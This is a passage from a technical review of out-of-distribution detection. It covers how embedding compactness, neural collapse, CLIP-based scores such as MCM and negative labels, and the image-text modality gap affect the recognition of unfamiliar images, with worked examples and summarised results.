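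Suppose 100 classes have anchors at right angles to one another, and the temperature is 0.1. An embedding on its own anchor has a logit of 10 for its own class and 0 for the 99 others, so the correct class gets a probability of 0.996. An embedding with a cosine of only 0.8 to its own anchor, and 0 to the others, still gets 0.968. If two images of the same class each have a cosine of 0.8 to the anchor but deviate from it in opposite directions, their cosine with each other is only 0.28.

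The fixed length of the embedding still creates some pressure towards compactness. An ordinary classifier can raise its confidence by making embeddings longer. When the length is fixed at 1, any part of the embedding that points in a direction irrelevant to the classes reduces the part that separates them. The loss is lower when all of the length goes into separating the classes, and images of one class then end up pointing the same way. How compact the classes become in practice depends on the loss, the network, the data and the length of training.

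Reading $\kappa$ as $1/t$ also suggests that a lower temperature makes tighter clusters, but the loss gives some reason to expect the opposite, because its pull towards the centre fades earlier at a lower temperature. At a temperature of 0.05, an embedding 60 degrees from its own anchor has a cosine of 0.5 and a logit of 10. It therefore gets the same probability, 0.996, as an embedding exactly on its anchor at a temperature of 0.1.

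### What happens when the anchors resemble one another

Text anchors are unlikely to be at right angles to each other, especially if they share a prompt template. The probabilities below instead assume that every pair of the 100 anchors has a cosine of 0.7. They are calculated for idealised anchors of length 1 at a temperature of 0.1, and do not come from a trained network.

| Anchors | Position of the embedding | Cosine with own anchor | Cosine with each other anchor | Probability of correct class |
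|---|---|---|---|---|
| At right angles | On its own anchor | 1 | 0 | 0.996 |
| Pairwise cosine 0.7 | On its own anchor | 1 | 0.7 | 0.17 |
| Pairwise cosine 0.7 | Best possible | 0.545 | −0.006 | 0.71 |

Each anchor is the sum of a part shared by all anchors, which cancels in the softmax, and a part of its own with a length of only $\sqrt{0.3}$, or about 0.55. The best embedding has no component in the shared direction, so it is about 57 degrees from its own anchor.

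An image embedding is therefore "aligned" when it is closer to the right anchor than to any other, even if it does not lie on that anchor. A class can still be perfectly compact if all its images share one embedding 57 degrees from the anchor. The classes can also be further apart than their anchors. In this example, the best embeddings for two different classes have a cosine of −0.01, although the anchors have a cosine of 0.7.

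Similar anchors even increase the pressure towards compactness, because they leave smaller differences between the logits, which has the same effect as a higher temperature. If an embedding drifts from the best position until its cosine with that position is 0.8, the probability of the correct class falls from 0.71 to 0.45. The same drift hardly lowers the probability when the anchors are at right angles.

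### Measuring compactness and the distance between classes

CIDER treats tightness and distance as separate goals, with one loss for each. Ming and colleagues call the loss described above the compactness loss. In place of text anchors it uses class means, which the method updates during training as a running average of each class's embeddings. The dispersion loss pushes the means apart:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dis}} = \frac{1}{C} \sum_{c} \log \bar{s}_c, \qquad \bar{s}_c = \frac{1}{C-1} \sum_{k \neq c} e^{\cos(\mu_c,\, \mu_k)/t}$$

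The dispersion loss is high when any two class means point in similar directions. The total loss is the dispersion loss plus twice the compactness loss.

Spreading the classes apart makes unknown images easier to detect because they tend to fall between known classes. A fox, for example, looks somewhat like both a cat and a dog. If the cat and dog means are 40 degrees apart, an embedding halfway between them is 20 degrees from each, which is about as far as a typical cat is from the cat mean. If the means are 90 degrees apart, the fox is 45 degrees from each and much easier to detect.

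Ming and colleagues measured compactness and dispersion on CIFAR-10. Compactness is the average cosine between each embedding and its class mean, and dispersion is the average cosine between pairs of class means. They converted both to degrees, so a smaller angle is better for compactness and a larger one is better for dispersion. They also measured how much farther unknown images lie from the nearest class mean than known images do, averaged over five sets of unknown images.

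| Training loss | Angle between class means | Angle between embedding and class mean | Extra angle for unknown images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 67.17° | 24.53° | 12.04° |
| Contrastive | 75.50° | 22.08° | 29.86° |
| CIDER | 87.53° | 21.35° | 42.51° |

With CIDER, the classes are only about 3 degrees tighter than with cross-entropy, but the class means are 20 degrees further apart and the gap between known and unknown images is 30 degrees wider. Greater tightness is unlikely to explain most of that wider gap. Distance between classes is a more likely explanation, but a comparison of three training methods that differ in several ways is not enough to confirm it.

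Training with each loss separately gives a more direct test. On CIFAR-100, the compactness loss alone reached an average AUROC of 85.67%, and adding the dispersion loss raised it to 87.67%. The dispersion loss alone gave an AUROC of 54.06%, barely above chance, and a classification accuracy of 2%, because it doesn't connect images to their classes. The gain from combining the losses was uneven. AUROC rose from 85.75% to 96.33% on LSUN but fell from 79.63% to 73.43% on Places365, although both datasets consist mostly of scenes.

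Text alignment has no dispersion loss, and its frozen anchors cannot move apart. The embeddings of different classes can still spread further apart than the anchors, as in the calculation above, so class separation should be measured by the angle between the class means of the embeddings. Du and colleagues illustrate their compact clusters with a t-SNE plot, a two-dimensional picture that preserves neither the angles between anchors nor those between class means.

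### Ordinary classifiers also become compact

Compactness doesn't require text. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied what happens when training continues after a classifier has stopped making mistakes on its training images. They trained 480 models, from three families of networks and on seven datasets including CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and found four changes that they call neural collapse:

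- The embeddings of each class's training images converge on their class mean.
- The class means, measured from the average of all the embeddings, approach equal lengths and equal angles. The cosine between any two approaches $-1/(C-1)$, the widest separation that $C$ equally spaced directions can have. This arrangement is called a simplex equiangular tight frame.
- The weight vectors of the last layer line up with the class means.
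- The classifier ends up choosing the class whose mean is nearest.

The final cosine is −0.11 for ten classes, an angle of about 96 degrees, and −0.01 for a hundred classes, almost a right angle.

Frozen text anchors cannot move to line up with the class means. The best embeddings for the 100 equally similar anchors above still form exactly the arrangement that Papyan and colleagues describe, because the part that all the anchors share cancels out. Real anchors are not equally similar, so the class means of an aligned classifier may form a less regular arrangement, with the dog mean closer to the wolf mean than to the truck mean.

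Neural collapse is a finding about training images, but a detector has to work on new ones. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that a ResNet-18 collapsed on CIFAR-10's training images but not on its test images. It also describes several settings where stronger collapse in training went with worse performance on test images or new tasks. Partial collapse is common, however. *MahaVar* (2026), a detection method that builds on neural collapse, notes that the same geometric patterns appear in many networks and tasks well before training fully converges.

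### From compact classes to detection

The case for compactness as an aid to detection has four steps:

1. Training gathers the embeddings of each known class around one direction.
2. New images of the known classes land in the same groups.
3. Images of unknown classes land outside the groups.
4. A score that measures closeness to the groups therefore separates known from unknown images.

The first step is well supported, with or without text. CIDER's angle of 21 degrees on test images indicates that the second holds approximately. The fourth follows from the others if the score suits the geometry. Tighter groups also help with the threshold, because a detector that must accept 95% of known images can draw a smaller boundary around them.

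The third step is the weak one. The alignment loss and CIDER's two losses use only known images, so they don't specify where the encoder should put unknown ones. Unknown images clearly don't land in random directions. With the cross-entropy network in the CIFAR-10 measurements, they were on average only 12 degrees further from the nearest class mean than known images were. If their directions were random, detection would be easy even with loose groups. In 768 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and a given class mean has a standard deviation of about 0.036, so a known image with a cosine of 0.5 would stand out by about 14 standard deviations.

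An encoder represents an unknown image using the features it learned for the known classes. If it kept only the features that help tell those classes apart, it may have discarded whatever makes the unknown image unusual. *BootOOD* (2025) regards neural collapse as a useful starting point for detection, but notes that many methods built on it assume a strong angular separation between known and unknown images.

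### When the encoder discards what makes an image unusual

*Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026) develops this objection for classifiers whose training images all come from one visual domain, such as satellite photographs or microscope slides. A land-use classifier has to distinguish forests from rivers, but it doesn't have to represent that an image is a satellite photograph, because every training image is one. Cross-entropy gives the network no reason to keep such information, and weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, tends to remove it.

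A simple linear model shows how this works. Suppose each input is the sum of a class signal along a direction $a$ and variation unrelated to the class. With a penalty on the size of the weights, the best linear encoder keeps only the component along $a$. An unknown input that matches a known input along $a$ but differs in every other direction then gets almost the same embedding.

For deep networks, Yang and colleagues divide the embedding space into the few directions along which the known classes vary most, which they call the class subspace, and all the rest. They prove an upper bound on how far the nearest-neighbour scores of known and unknown images can differ:

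$$W_1(S_{\text{ID}}, S_{\text{OOD}}) \le \varepsilon + 4\tau^2$$

The left side is the Wasserstein distance, the average amount one group's scores would have to shift to match the other's. On the right, $\varepsilon$ is the difference between known and unknown images within the class subspace, and $\tau^2$ limits the average squared length of the part of an embedding outside that subspace. If both are small, the two groups' scores barely differ. Yang and colleagues derive similar bounds for softmax confidence and the energy score, and argue that the Mahalanobis score fails for the same reason.

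The proof assumes the point in dispute, that unknown images also have little length outside the class subspace, and the measurements support this only partly. The embeddings became very narrow on six of the eight datasets. For example, a classifier of six kinds of colon tissue had embeddings of 2,048 numbers that effectively varied in about five directions. But in 38 of 40 train-test splits, unknown images still had more length outside the class subspace than known images did, so this length remained a warning signal, though a weakened one.

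The detection results point the same way. Yang and colleagues use the same reversed FPR@95 as Zhang and colleagues, which counts known images wrongly flagged, so the figures are not comparable with the FPR95 values elsewhere. The unknown images came either from a different visual domain or from classes held back from the same domain. These are averages over the eight datasets, in percent, for the Mahalanobis score:

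| Training | Different domain | Same domain |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 25.55 | 70.12 |
| Contrastive | 32.02 | 80.76 |
| Cross-entropy with teacher | 13.94 | 59.07 |
| Teacher alone | 1.09 | 81.21 |

Contrastive training did worse than cross-entropy in both tests. The nearest-neighbour score was also worse for images from a different domain (44.39% against 34.98%, where lower is better), but better for held-back classes (64.68% against 70.28%). Yang and colleagues suggest that contrastive training makes classes more compact without restoring the lost directions. This is plausible, but in their comparison they report only detection scores for the contrastive network, not how compact its classes were.

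The teacher is DINOv2, an image model trained without labels on a wide range of pictures. During training, the classifier also has to predict the part of DINOv2's features that does not distinguish the known classes. Detection improved in both tests, as expected if discarded information was the problem. However, DINOv2 learned from far more images than the classifier, so the improvement may not come only from keeping directions the classifier would otherwise have dropped. Used alone, DINOv2 recognised images from another domain almost perfectly but did worse than the ordinary classifier on held-back classes. Keeping information about the domain is evidently not enough when the unknown class looks much like the known ones.

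### Recent evidence for and against compactness

*Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (Harun, Gallardo and Kanan, 2025) provides the most direct evidence in favour. Harun and colleagues compared the layers of a VGG17 network trained on ImageNet-100 and found that layers with stronger collapse detected unknown images better, with a correlation of 0.77. They then built networks in which a penalty keeps the main encoder's embeddings spread out, while a projector after the encoder produces a second, collapsed set of embeddings. The projector's weights are frozen as a simplex equiangular tight frame.

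With VGG17, the average FPR95 over eight sets of unknown images was 65.10% in the projector and 87.62% in the encoder. The projector's features were much less useful for learning new classes, with an error of 66.36% against 41.85% for the encoder's. Harun and colleagues therefore agree with Yang and colleagues that collapse discards information about unfamiliar images. In Harun and colleagues' experiments, enough information remained to detect these images even when there was too little to classify them.

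The effect of collapse is easier to isolate by comparing a frozen projector with a trainable one in the same position than by comparing an encoder with a projector, which is closer to the output. The frozen projector had stronger collapse (0.393 against 0.498, where lower means tighter) and a lower FPR95 (65.10% against 74.00%). This comparison is also the most similar to using frozen text anchors, although the projector's directions have no connection with language.

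Other results from the same experiments do not fit this pattern. A projector with one layer instead of two produced slightly tighter classes (0.375), but its FPR95 was 87.37%. Its class means were further from the ideal equal spacing, which again suggests that the arrangement of the classes matters at least as much as their tightness. With a small vision transformer, the full method improved FPR95 from 90.17% to 83.16%, even though the classes were looser than in the ordinary network.

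Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, reports the opposite effect for CenterLoss, a common training penalty that makes classes more compact. On CIFAR-10, adding it improved classification but lowered the average AUROC of a detector based on the Mahalanobis score from 94.83% to 93.66%. Ray attributes the drop to overly tight clusters reducing the margins between classes and distorting the pattern of variation the score relies on. This is weak evidence against compactness in general, because the difference is small, the known classes come from a single dataset, and the detector's final stage was trained on house-number images from the same collection as one of the three test sets.

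*Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) also attributes detection failures to neural collapse, here on images with simple geometric structure, which should be easy to recognise as unfamiliar. Researchers also disagree about what earlier work by Haas and colleagues shows. Harun and colleagues cite it as evidence that inducing neural collapse improves detection, while Yang and colleagues cite it as evidence that representations close to collapse harm detection.

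Differences in training data may explain much of the conflict. Yang and colleagues limit their objection to single-domain classifiers. CIFAR-10 and ImageNet contain animals, vehicles and many other objects in varied settings, so the features that separate their classes also respond to many kinds of unfamiliar image. Most tests of text-aligned classifiers use such datasets. A compact space that works well on them could fail on satellite photographs or tissue samples.

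Text anchors would not necessarily prevent that failure. The anchors for "satellite photo of a forest" and "satellite photo of a river" both contain information about satellite photographs, but only in the part that all the anchors share. That part doesn't affect the softmax loss, so training gives the encoder no more incentive to represent the domain than one-hot labels would. A loss that pulls each image all the way to its anchor, like the cosine loss of Shalev and colleagues, would at least place known images near the shared direction, but nothing in it would keep unknown images away from that direction.

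## How is an unfamiliar image recognised in a space shared with text?

Once images and class names share a space, a detector can compare a new image directly with the names. Most detectors built on CLIP do this. They usually leave both of CLIP's encoders frozen, so a user only has to supply the names of the known classes. TagFog doesn't compare new images with names, because it drops its text anchors after training.

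### Maximum concept matching

The standard score of this kind is maximum concept matching (MCM), which Ming and colleagues proposed in 2022. It puts each class name into a phrase such as "this is a photo of a dog", computes the cosine $s_i$ between the image and each phrase, applies a softmax, and takes the largest value:

$$S_{\text{MCM}}(x) = \max_i \frac{e^{s_i(x)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j(x)/\tau}}$$

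Here $K$ is the number of known classes and $\tau$ is the temperature, normally 1. CLIP's cosines between images and class names mostly lie between 0.1 and 0.3, so the invented values in this example stay in that range:

| Image | Dog | Wolf | Truck | MCM score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog photograph (ID) | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.357 |
| Sunflower photograph (OOD) | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.337 |

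With three classes the score cannot fall below 1/3, and both images' scores are close to that minimum because a temperature of 1 turns small differences in cosine into small differences in probability. Detection still works because a threshold of 0.35 accepts the dog and rejects the sunflower.

### Why apply a softmax at all?

The highest cosine alone would also separate these two images, and for ordinary classifiers the softmax tends to make detection worse. Ming and colleagues argue that CLIP is different. Cross-entropy training pushes an ordinary classifier's logit for the correct class far above the others, and a softmax exaggerates the lead, whereas CLIP's cosines are much more even. On ImageNet, the highest cosines of known and unknown images overlap heavily, but a known image's best match stands out more clearly from its other matches, and the softmax measures this lead.

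They support the argument with a theorem. It assumes that an unknown image has nearly equal cosines with all the class names except its best match. More precisely, the second-highest cosine $s_{(2)}$ exceeds the average of all cosines but the highest by less than some small $\delta$. If so, the softmax score accepts no more unknown images than the plain highest cosine does, provided the temperature is above

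$$T = \frac{\lambda (K-1)(\lambda_0 + \delta - s_{(2)})}{K\lambda - 1}$$

where $\lambda$ and $\lambda_0$ are the detection thresholds with and without the softmax. For ImageNet-100, Ming and colleagues read off values of about 0.011 for $\lambda$, 0.26 for $\lambda_0$, 0.03 for $\delta$ and 0.23 for $s_{(2)}$. These give $T \approx 0.65$, which is below the temperature of 1 that they use.

This check is fragile because $K\lambda - 1$ is close to zero, so even slight rounding of $\lambda$ changes $T$ considerably. A threshold of 0.0105 would give a $T$ of 1.25, and one of 0.0115 would give 0.46. The experiments are more convincing. On ImageNet-1k, removing the softmax raised the average FPR95 from 42.74% to 69.08%. But when the known classes were pet breeds, removing it lowered FPR95 from 1.70% to 0.14%.

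### What the softmax discards

Like ordinary softmax confidence, MCM stays the same when every cosine changes by the same amount. It therefore gives the same score, 1/3, to an image with a cosine of 0.30 to all three names and to one with a cosine of 0.10 to all three, although the second is further from every class. An unknown image with cosines of 0.16, 0.10 and 0.01, each 0.14 lower than the dog photograph's, would get the same score as the dog photograph, 0.357.

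De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026), in *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, call the highest cosine the level and its lead over the average cosine the sharpness. They show that when the temperature is much larger than the spread of the cosines, MCM is approximately

$$S_{\text{MCM}} \approx \frac{1}{K} + \frac{1}{K\tau}\Big(\max_i s_i - \operatorname{mean}_i s_i\Big)$$

For the dog photograph, the lead is 0.30 − 0.23 = 0.07. The approximation then gives 0.357, the same as the exact score, so MCM measures sharpness almost exclusively.

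Whether that is a weakness depends on the known classes. When these were bird species (CUB-200), the highest cosine alone separated known from unknown images almost perfectly. In one of the audit's tests, its FPR95 was about 2%, compared with 23% for MCM. On satellite images and line drawings, even known images had no clear best match, and MCM performed close to chance.

De la Jara and colleagues address this by converting the original score, the level and the sharpness into percentiles among known images, then using the lowest of the three, so an image must look normal by all three measures to pass. In this method, the level and sharpness also include evidence from parts of the image. The method lowered MCM's FPR95 from 42.6% to 30.5%, averaged over three families of datasets. Replacing the two added measures with random noise raised FPR95 to 54.1%, so the gain does not come simply from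 being stricter. The method needs a sample of known images, but they don't have to be labelled.

### Negative labels

MCM compares the sunflower with "dog", "wolf" and "truck" but never asks whether some other word would fit better. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, add such words. Their method, NegLabel, takes its candidates from the nouns and adjectives in WordNet, a large lexical database of English, and selects negative labels in three steps:

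1. CLIP's text encoder computes a vector for every candidate and every known class name.
2. Each candidate gets a distance from the known classes. The distance to one class is the negative cosine, and the candidate's overall distance is the 5th percentile of these values.
3. The 10,000 candidates with the largest overall distances become the negative labels.

The percentile keeps one unusual class name from ruling out many useful words. Selection needs no images and takes a few minutes.

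The score is the share of an image's total similarity that falls on the known classes:

$$S_{\text{NegLabel}}(x) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{s_i(x)/\tau}}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{s_i(x)/\tau} + \sum_{j=1}^{M} e^{\tilde{s}_j(x)/\tau}}$$

Here $\tilde{s}_j$ is the image's cosine similarity with the $j$-th of the $M$ negative labels. The temperature is 0.01, a hundredth of MCM's. The numerator sums over all the known classes, so confusing a husky with a malamute does not lower the score if both are known.

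Adding "blossom" and "violin" as negative labels to the earlier example gives:

| Image | Dog | Wolf | Truck | Blossom | Violin | NegLabel score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog photograph (ID) | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 1.000 |
| Sunflower photograph (OOD) | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.010 |

"Blossom" scores only 0.05 higher than "dog" on the sunflower photograph, but at this temperature that difference gives it 99% of the total. The gap between the two images is wider partly because the temperature is lower. MCM at 0.01 would give them scores of 0.998 and 0.665.

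Negative labels can also restore information that MCM discards about how similar an image is to the known classes overall. Suppose a single negative label has a cosine of 0.20 with each of two images. An image with a cosine of 0.30 to all three known classes then scores almost 1, while one with a cosine of 0.10 to all three scores about 0.0001. If the negative label's cosine also fell by 0.20 from the first image to the second, the two scores would be equal, as they are under MCM.

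Jiang and colleagues use a simple counting model to explain why having many labels helps. If each negative label independently matches a known image with a probability of 1% and an unknown image with a probability of 2%, then 1,000 labels give an expected 10 and 20 matches, with standard deviations of about 3 and 4. With 10,000 labels, the expected numbers are 100 and 200, with standard deviations of about 10 and 14, so the two groups hardly overlap. However, real words are not independent, and only a limited number differ clearly from every known class.

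The ablation results on ImageNet-1k reflect this limit. "Grouped" means the method splits the labels into 100 groups, computes a score with each group and averages the scores, so one accidental match affects only one group's score.

| Negative labels | Average FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|
| None (MCM) | 43.93 |
| 10,000 random words, grouped | 34.69 |
| 1,000 selected words, grouped | 36.14 |
| 10,000 selected words, not grouped | 28.19 |
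| 10,000 selected words, grouped | 25.40 |
| 50,000 selected words, grouped | 31.67 |

Even random words do better than MCM, although NegLabel's different temperature and numerator may contribute. The average also combines very different results across test sets. FPR95 fell from 32.20% to 1.91% on iNaturalist but only from 58.50% to 43.56% on Textures. WordNet's many plant names probably help with iNaturalist's plant images.

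### When a negative label overlaps a known class

A negative label can also match known images. *NegRefine* (Ansari, Wang and Xiong, 2025) gives the example of a daisy photograph from ImageNet, where "daisy" is a known class. The photograph's cosine similarity was 0.319 with "daisy", but 0.348 with the negative label "blue-eyed african daisy" and 0.342 with "african daisy". With only these three labels, the NegLabel formula would give the photograph a score of about 0.03, and the detector would very likely reject it.

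NegLabel's selection rule allows such overlaps. With 1,000 known classes, using the 5th percentile leaves out roughly the 50 class names most similar to a candidate word, so a word that closely resembles only "daisy" can still count as distant. Proper nouns cause a similar problem. A beach photograph matched "costa rica" better than "beach", presumably because many captions in CLIP's training data mention the country alongside its beaches.

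NegRefine uses a language model to check whether each negative label is a proper noun or a subcategory of one of the ten known classes most similar to it, and removes the labels that are. Removing a proper noun such as "tobago" should have little effect on detection, because unknown images of islands can still match "island".

Filtering doesn't help when a picture shows both a known and an unknown object. An ImageNet photograph of a bee on a flower had a cosine similarity of 0.302 with "bee" and 0.319 with the negative label "tickseed sunflower". NegRefine therefore also tests the combined phrase "bee and tickseed sunflower", which reached 0.344. The increase is evidence that the bee is present, and it raises the image's score. For an unknown image, adding the name of an absent class should not improve the match.

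On four test sets chosen to contain few mislabelled known images, NegRefine had an average FPR95 of 30.12%, compared with 35.11% for NegLabel and 52.59% for MCM. On NINCO, the near-OOD set of the four, NegRefine still accepted 61.96% of the unknown images.

### When no negative label fits

The opposite failure occurs when the vocabulary has no word for the unknown image. In the example, replacing "blossom" with "teapot", which has a cosine of 0.12, raises the sunflower's score from 0.010 to 0.98. The dog photograph still scores higher, but a detector that must accept 95% of known images might well accept the sunflower too.

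De la Jara and colleagues found this kind of failure outside ImageNet. NegLabel's selection rule hardly adapts to the task. For other sets of known classes, it chose 89.5% to 93.0% of the same words as for ImageNet. Compared with MCM, NegLabel improved FPR95 by 13.1 points on ImageNet but worsened it by 6.8 points on CIFAR-100 and 38.4 points on handwritten digits. They attribute the difference to gaps in WordNet's coverage, which a different selection rule would not fill.

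For near-OOD images, avoiding one of the two failures makes the other more likely. When "dog" is a known label and "wolf" is not, the best negative label for an image of a wolf is "wolf", but a rule that selects distant words is likely to reject it. Generating candidates with a language model helps only if the next step keeps the close ones. *NegAS* (2026), which detects unknown objects within images, generates candidates this way but then keeps those with the lowest minimum similarity to the known labels. Taken literally, that rule can keep a word close to "dog" if it is far from "truck", so it does not reliably exclude words that overlap with known labels or select useful close ones.

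*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 655 hard cases, all images that ImageNet's makers had wrongly assigned to one of its 1,000 classes. One shows a Denison barb, a small fish, labelled "electric ray". More than half show a close relative of the class on the label. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested NegLabel with negative labels taken from WordNet and with ones that a language model proposed as plausible unknown categories. They also tested many scores that use no negative labels. No combination of model and score had an FPR95 below 51%.

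### Training a detector on text alone

A detector can learn vectors that mark where unknown images lie, rather than rely on chosen negative words, and text is an easy source of training examples. In *Textual Training for the Hassle-Free Removal of Unwanted Visual Data*, Lee, Mok and colleagues (2024) train such vectors without any images.

Their reasoning starts with a simple classifier. Let $u_{\text{in}}$ and $u_{\text{out}}$ be the average vectors of texts about known and unknown things, and let $v_{\text{in}}$ and $v_{\text{out}}$ be the averages for the corresponding images. Under their assumptions, the best direction for separating the two groups of texts is

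$$w = \frac{u_{\text{out}} - u_{\text{in}}}{\|u_{\text{out}} - u_{\text{in}}\|}$$

If CLIP has aligned images and text well, texts about known things are more similar to known images than to unknown ones, and texts about unknown things are more similar to unknown images. Together, these conditions imply that $w \cdot v_{\text{out}} > w \cdot v_{\text{in}}$, so the direction $w$, learned from text, also gives unknown images higher scores than known ones, at least on average.

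Lee and colleagues further conclude that the two image averages fall on opposite sides of zero. This follows from the two conditions only if each image average is also more similar to its own group's text average than to the other group's. A detector doesn't need this stronger result if its threshold is set using known images, but a threshold set using text alone could be in the wrong place.

HFTT keeps CLIP frozen and learns ten vectors in the shared space. It estimates the probability that an input is unknown as the ten vectors' share of the input's total similarity to those vectors and the known class names. Apart from the temperature, this is 1 minus the NegLabel score, with learned vectors in place of words.

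HFTT creates training texts by inserting about 370,000 English words into prompts and labelling them all "unknown", even those that name a known class. A second set of prompts contains only the known class names and is labelled "known". This avoids having to check each word for overlap with the known classes. The loss also gives more weight to texts that the detector currently classifies as known, which moves the boundary closer to the known classes. Training takes less than two minutes on one GPU.

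On ImageNet-1k, HFTT had an average FPR95 of 33.33%, compared with 41.25% for MCM in the same experiments. Jiang and colleagues report a lower rate, 25.40%, for NegLabel on the same four test sets. HFTT did better than NegLabel at recognising hateful images, where the "known classes" were antisemitic and Islamophobic phrases. It mistook 1.83% of harmless images for hateful ones, against 4.49% for NegLabel and 77.45% for MCM. The energy score, which retains the overall level of similarity, mistook 17.43%. Many of the phrases presumably resemble one another, so a hateful image may match several of them about equally well, leaving little sharpness for MCM to measure.

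Text is a poor substitute where CLIP connects words and pictures poorly, a limitation that Lee and colleagues acknowledge. Satellite images and line drawings may be such cases, because they matched their class names only weakly in De la Jara and colleagues' tests. Words also describe some visual differences badly, and a prompt built around a single word doesn't specify image quality or viewpoint. Even where CLIP works well, the argument concerns averages, so it may not hold for a wolf photograph close to the dog anchor.

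### Are text anchors better than images of the known classes?

Nearest-neighbour and Mahalanobis scores compare a test image with images of the known classes rather than with the text anchors. They therefore need a collection of such images, whereas MCM and NegLabel need only names.

Ming and colleagues compared the two approaches on the same CLIP image encoder. The known classes were ten ImageNet categories, and the unknown images came from twenty similar categories, including the wolves mentioned earlier. MCM had an AUROC of 98.71%, 13.1 points higher than the Mahalanobis score's 85.60%. When they swapped the known and unknown categories, MCM led by 8.2 points.

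The size of this lead depends heavily on the baseline. Ming and colleagues computed the Mahalanobis score on unnormalised embeddings. Rozumnyi and colleagues later compared 21 scores on eight image classifiers and found that versions of the Mahalanobis score with normalised embeddings were the best for six of them, which suggests that normalisation matters. Softmax confidence from a classifier trained on CLIP's image features also reached 98.31% on the same ten known classes, only 0.4 points below MCM. This classifier was trained on labelled images but did not need the meanings of the class names.

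The result also reversed on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds against land or water backgrounds. The Mahalanobis score had a lower FPR95 than MCM (2.21% against 5.87%) when the unknown images had the same backgrounds but no birds. On ImageNet-1k, MCM had a much higher AUROC than Mahalanobis (90.77% against 73.14%), but the energy score of a linear classifier trained on the same image features reached 92.26%.

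The evidence on the nearest-neighbour score is less direct because the comparison changes the encoder as well as the score. Jiang and colleagues list its FPR95 on ImageNet-1k as 42.19%, well above NegLabel's 25.40%, but they computed the nearest-neighbour figure with a CLIP model fine-tuned on ImageNet.

De la Jara and colleagues provide the broadest comparison on one frozen CLIP model. These are FPR95 values in percent:

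| Known classes | Highest cosine | MCM | NegLabel | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | 72.7 | 60.0 | 46.2 | 96.6 |
| ImageNet-200 | 45.7 | 32.2 | 29.3 | 86.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 14.5 | 19.4 | 36.1 | 18.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 61.5 | 82.4 | 88.7 | 37.7 |
| Handwritten digits | 23.5 | 30.8 | 69.0 | 0.2 |

NegLabel performs best on both ImageNet tasks and worst on the other three. The Mahalanobis score shows almost the opposite pattern, with a large advantage on CIFAR-100 and digits. De la Jara and colleagues suggest that the Mahalanobis score works well when the embeddings of the known classes form compact groups, and performs poorly on a dataset as broad as ImageNet.

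The Mahalanobis score in this comparison still depends partly on text. Computing it requires knowing which images belong to which class, and De la Jara and colleagues used labels that CLIP predicted from the class names instead of the true labels. In Ming and colleagues' tests, the same type of CLIP model classified only 67% of ImageNet-1k images correctly, so many images probably contributed to the wrong class mean. True labels might narrow the gap on ImageNet, although Ming and colleagues also found the Mahalanobis score weak there.

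## What does the gap between image and text vectors do, and can training close it?

CLIP places its image vectors in one region of the shared space and its text vectors in another. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, named this separation the modality gap and defined it as the difference between the average image vector and the average text vector:

$$\Delta_{\text{gap}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i$$

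Here $x_i$ is the normalised vector of an image and $y_i$ that of its caption. For 5,000 captioned photographs, the gap had a length of 0.82, on a sphere where points are at most 2 apart. Liang and colleagues found similar gaps in models that pair text with videos, medical images or amino-acid sequences.

In CLIP, the average cosine was 0.47 between two images and 0.51 between two texts. The squared length of the gap equals the sum of these averages minus twice the average cosine between an image and a text. If the two averages and the gap's measured length all describe the same embeddings, the average cosine between an image and a text is about 0.15. This fits the range of 0.1 to 0.3 for images and class names, and it means a photograph of a dog is typically closer to a photograph of a truck than to the words "a photo of a dog".

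Recent work still reports the gap. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) calls it pronounced in CLIP-like models, and *GP-Adapter* (2026), a detection method that learns from a few images per class, notes a systematic offset between image and text vectors.

### Where the gap comes from

Part of the gap exists before training starts. Liang and colleagues found that a network with random weights maps all its inputs into a narrow cone. In a randomly initialised ResNet, the average cosine similarity between two embeddings was 0.99, even when the inputs were noise. They also proved that, under mild conditions, a random layer followed by ReLU (which sets negative numbers to zero) very probably brings two vectors closer in direction. The cone therefore narrows with depth. Different random weights produce different cones, so the embeddings from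 CLIP's image and text encoders start out in separate cones.

CLIP's training does not bring the image and text cones together. Liang and colleagues moved the image and text vectors of a trained CLIP model towards each other in small steps and recomputed the loss each time. At CLIP's learned temperature of 0.01, the loss was lowest at the original distance of 0.82. At higher temperatures, closing the gap lowered the loss. Fine-tuning at temperatures of 0.1 and 1 greatly reduced or closed the gap, while fine-tuning at lower temperatures left it open.

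They also trained two small CLIP models from scratch, one with the gap removed at the start. Its gap grew from 0.04 to 0.75 during training, while the ordinary model's gap grew from 1.19 to 1.30. Both the starting position and the loss therefore contribute to the gap.

A simulation with six image-text pairs suggests why a low temperature keeps image and text vectors apart. Closing the gap raised the loss only when some images were closer to another image's caption than to their own. At a temperature of 0.01, an image whose cosine with a wrong caption is 0.1 higher than with its own adds about 10 to the loss. A wide gap shrinks the differences between cosines, which probably limits how much such errors add to the loss.

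Researchers still disagree about what causes the gap. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists rival explanations that include insufficient training and captions that contain less information than the images. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) removed several proposed causes in a simulation, found that a gap remained after training, and concluded that contrastive training itself produces it.

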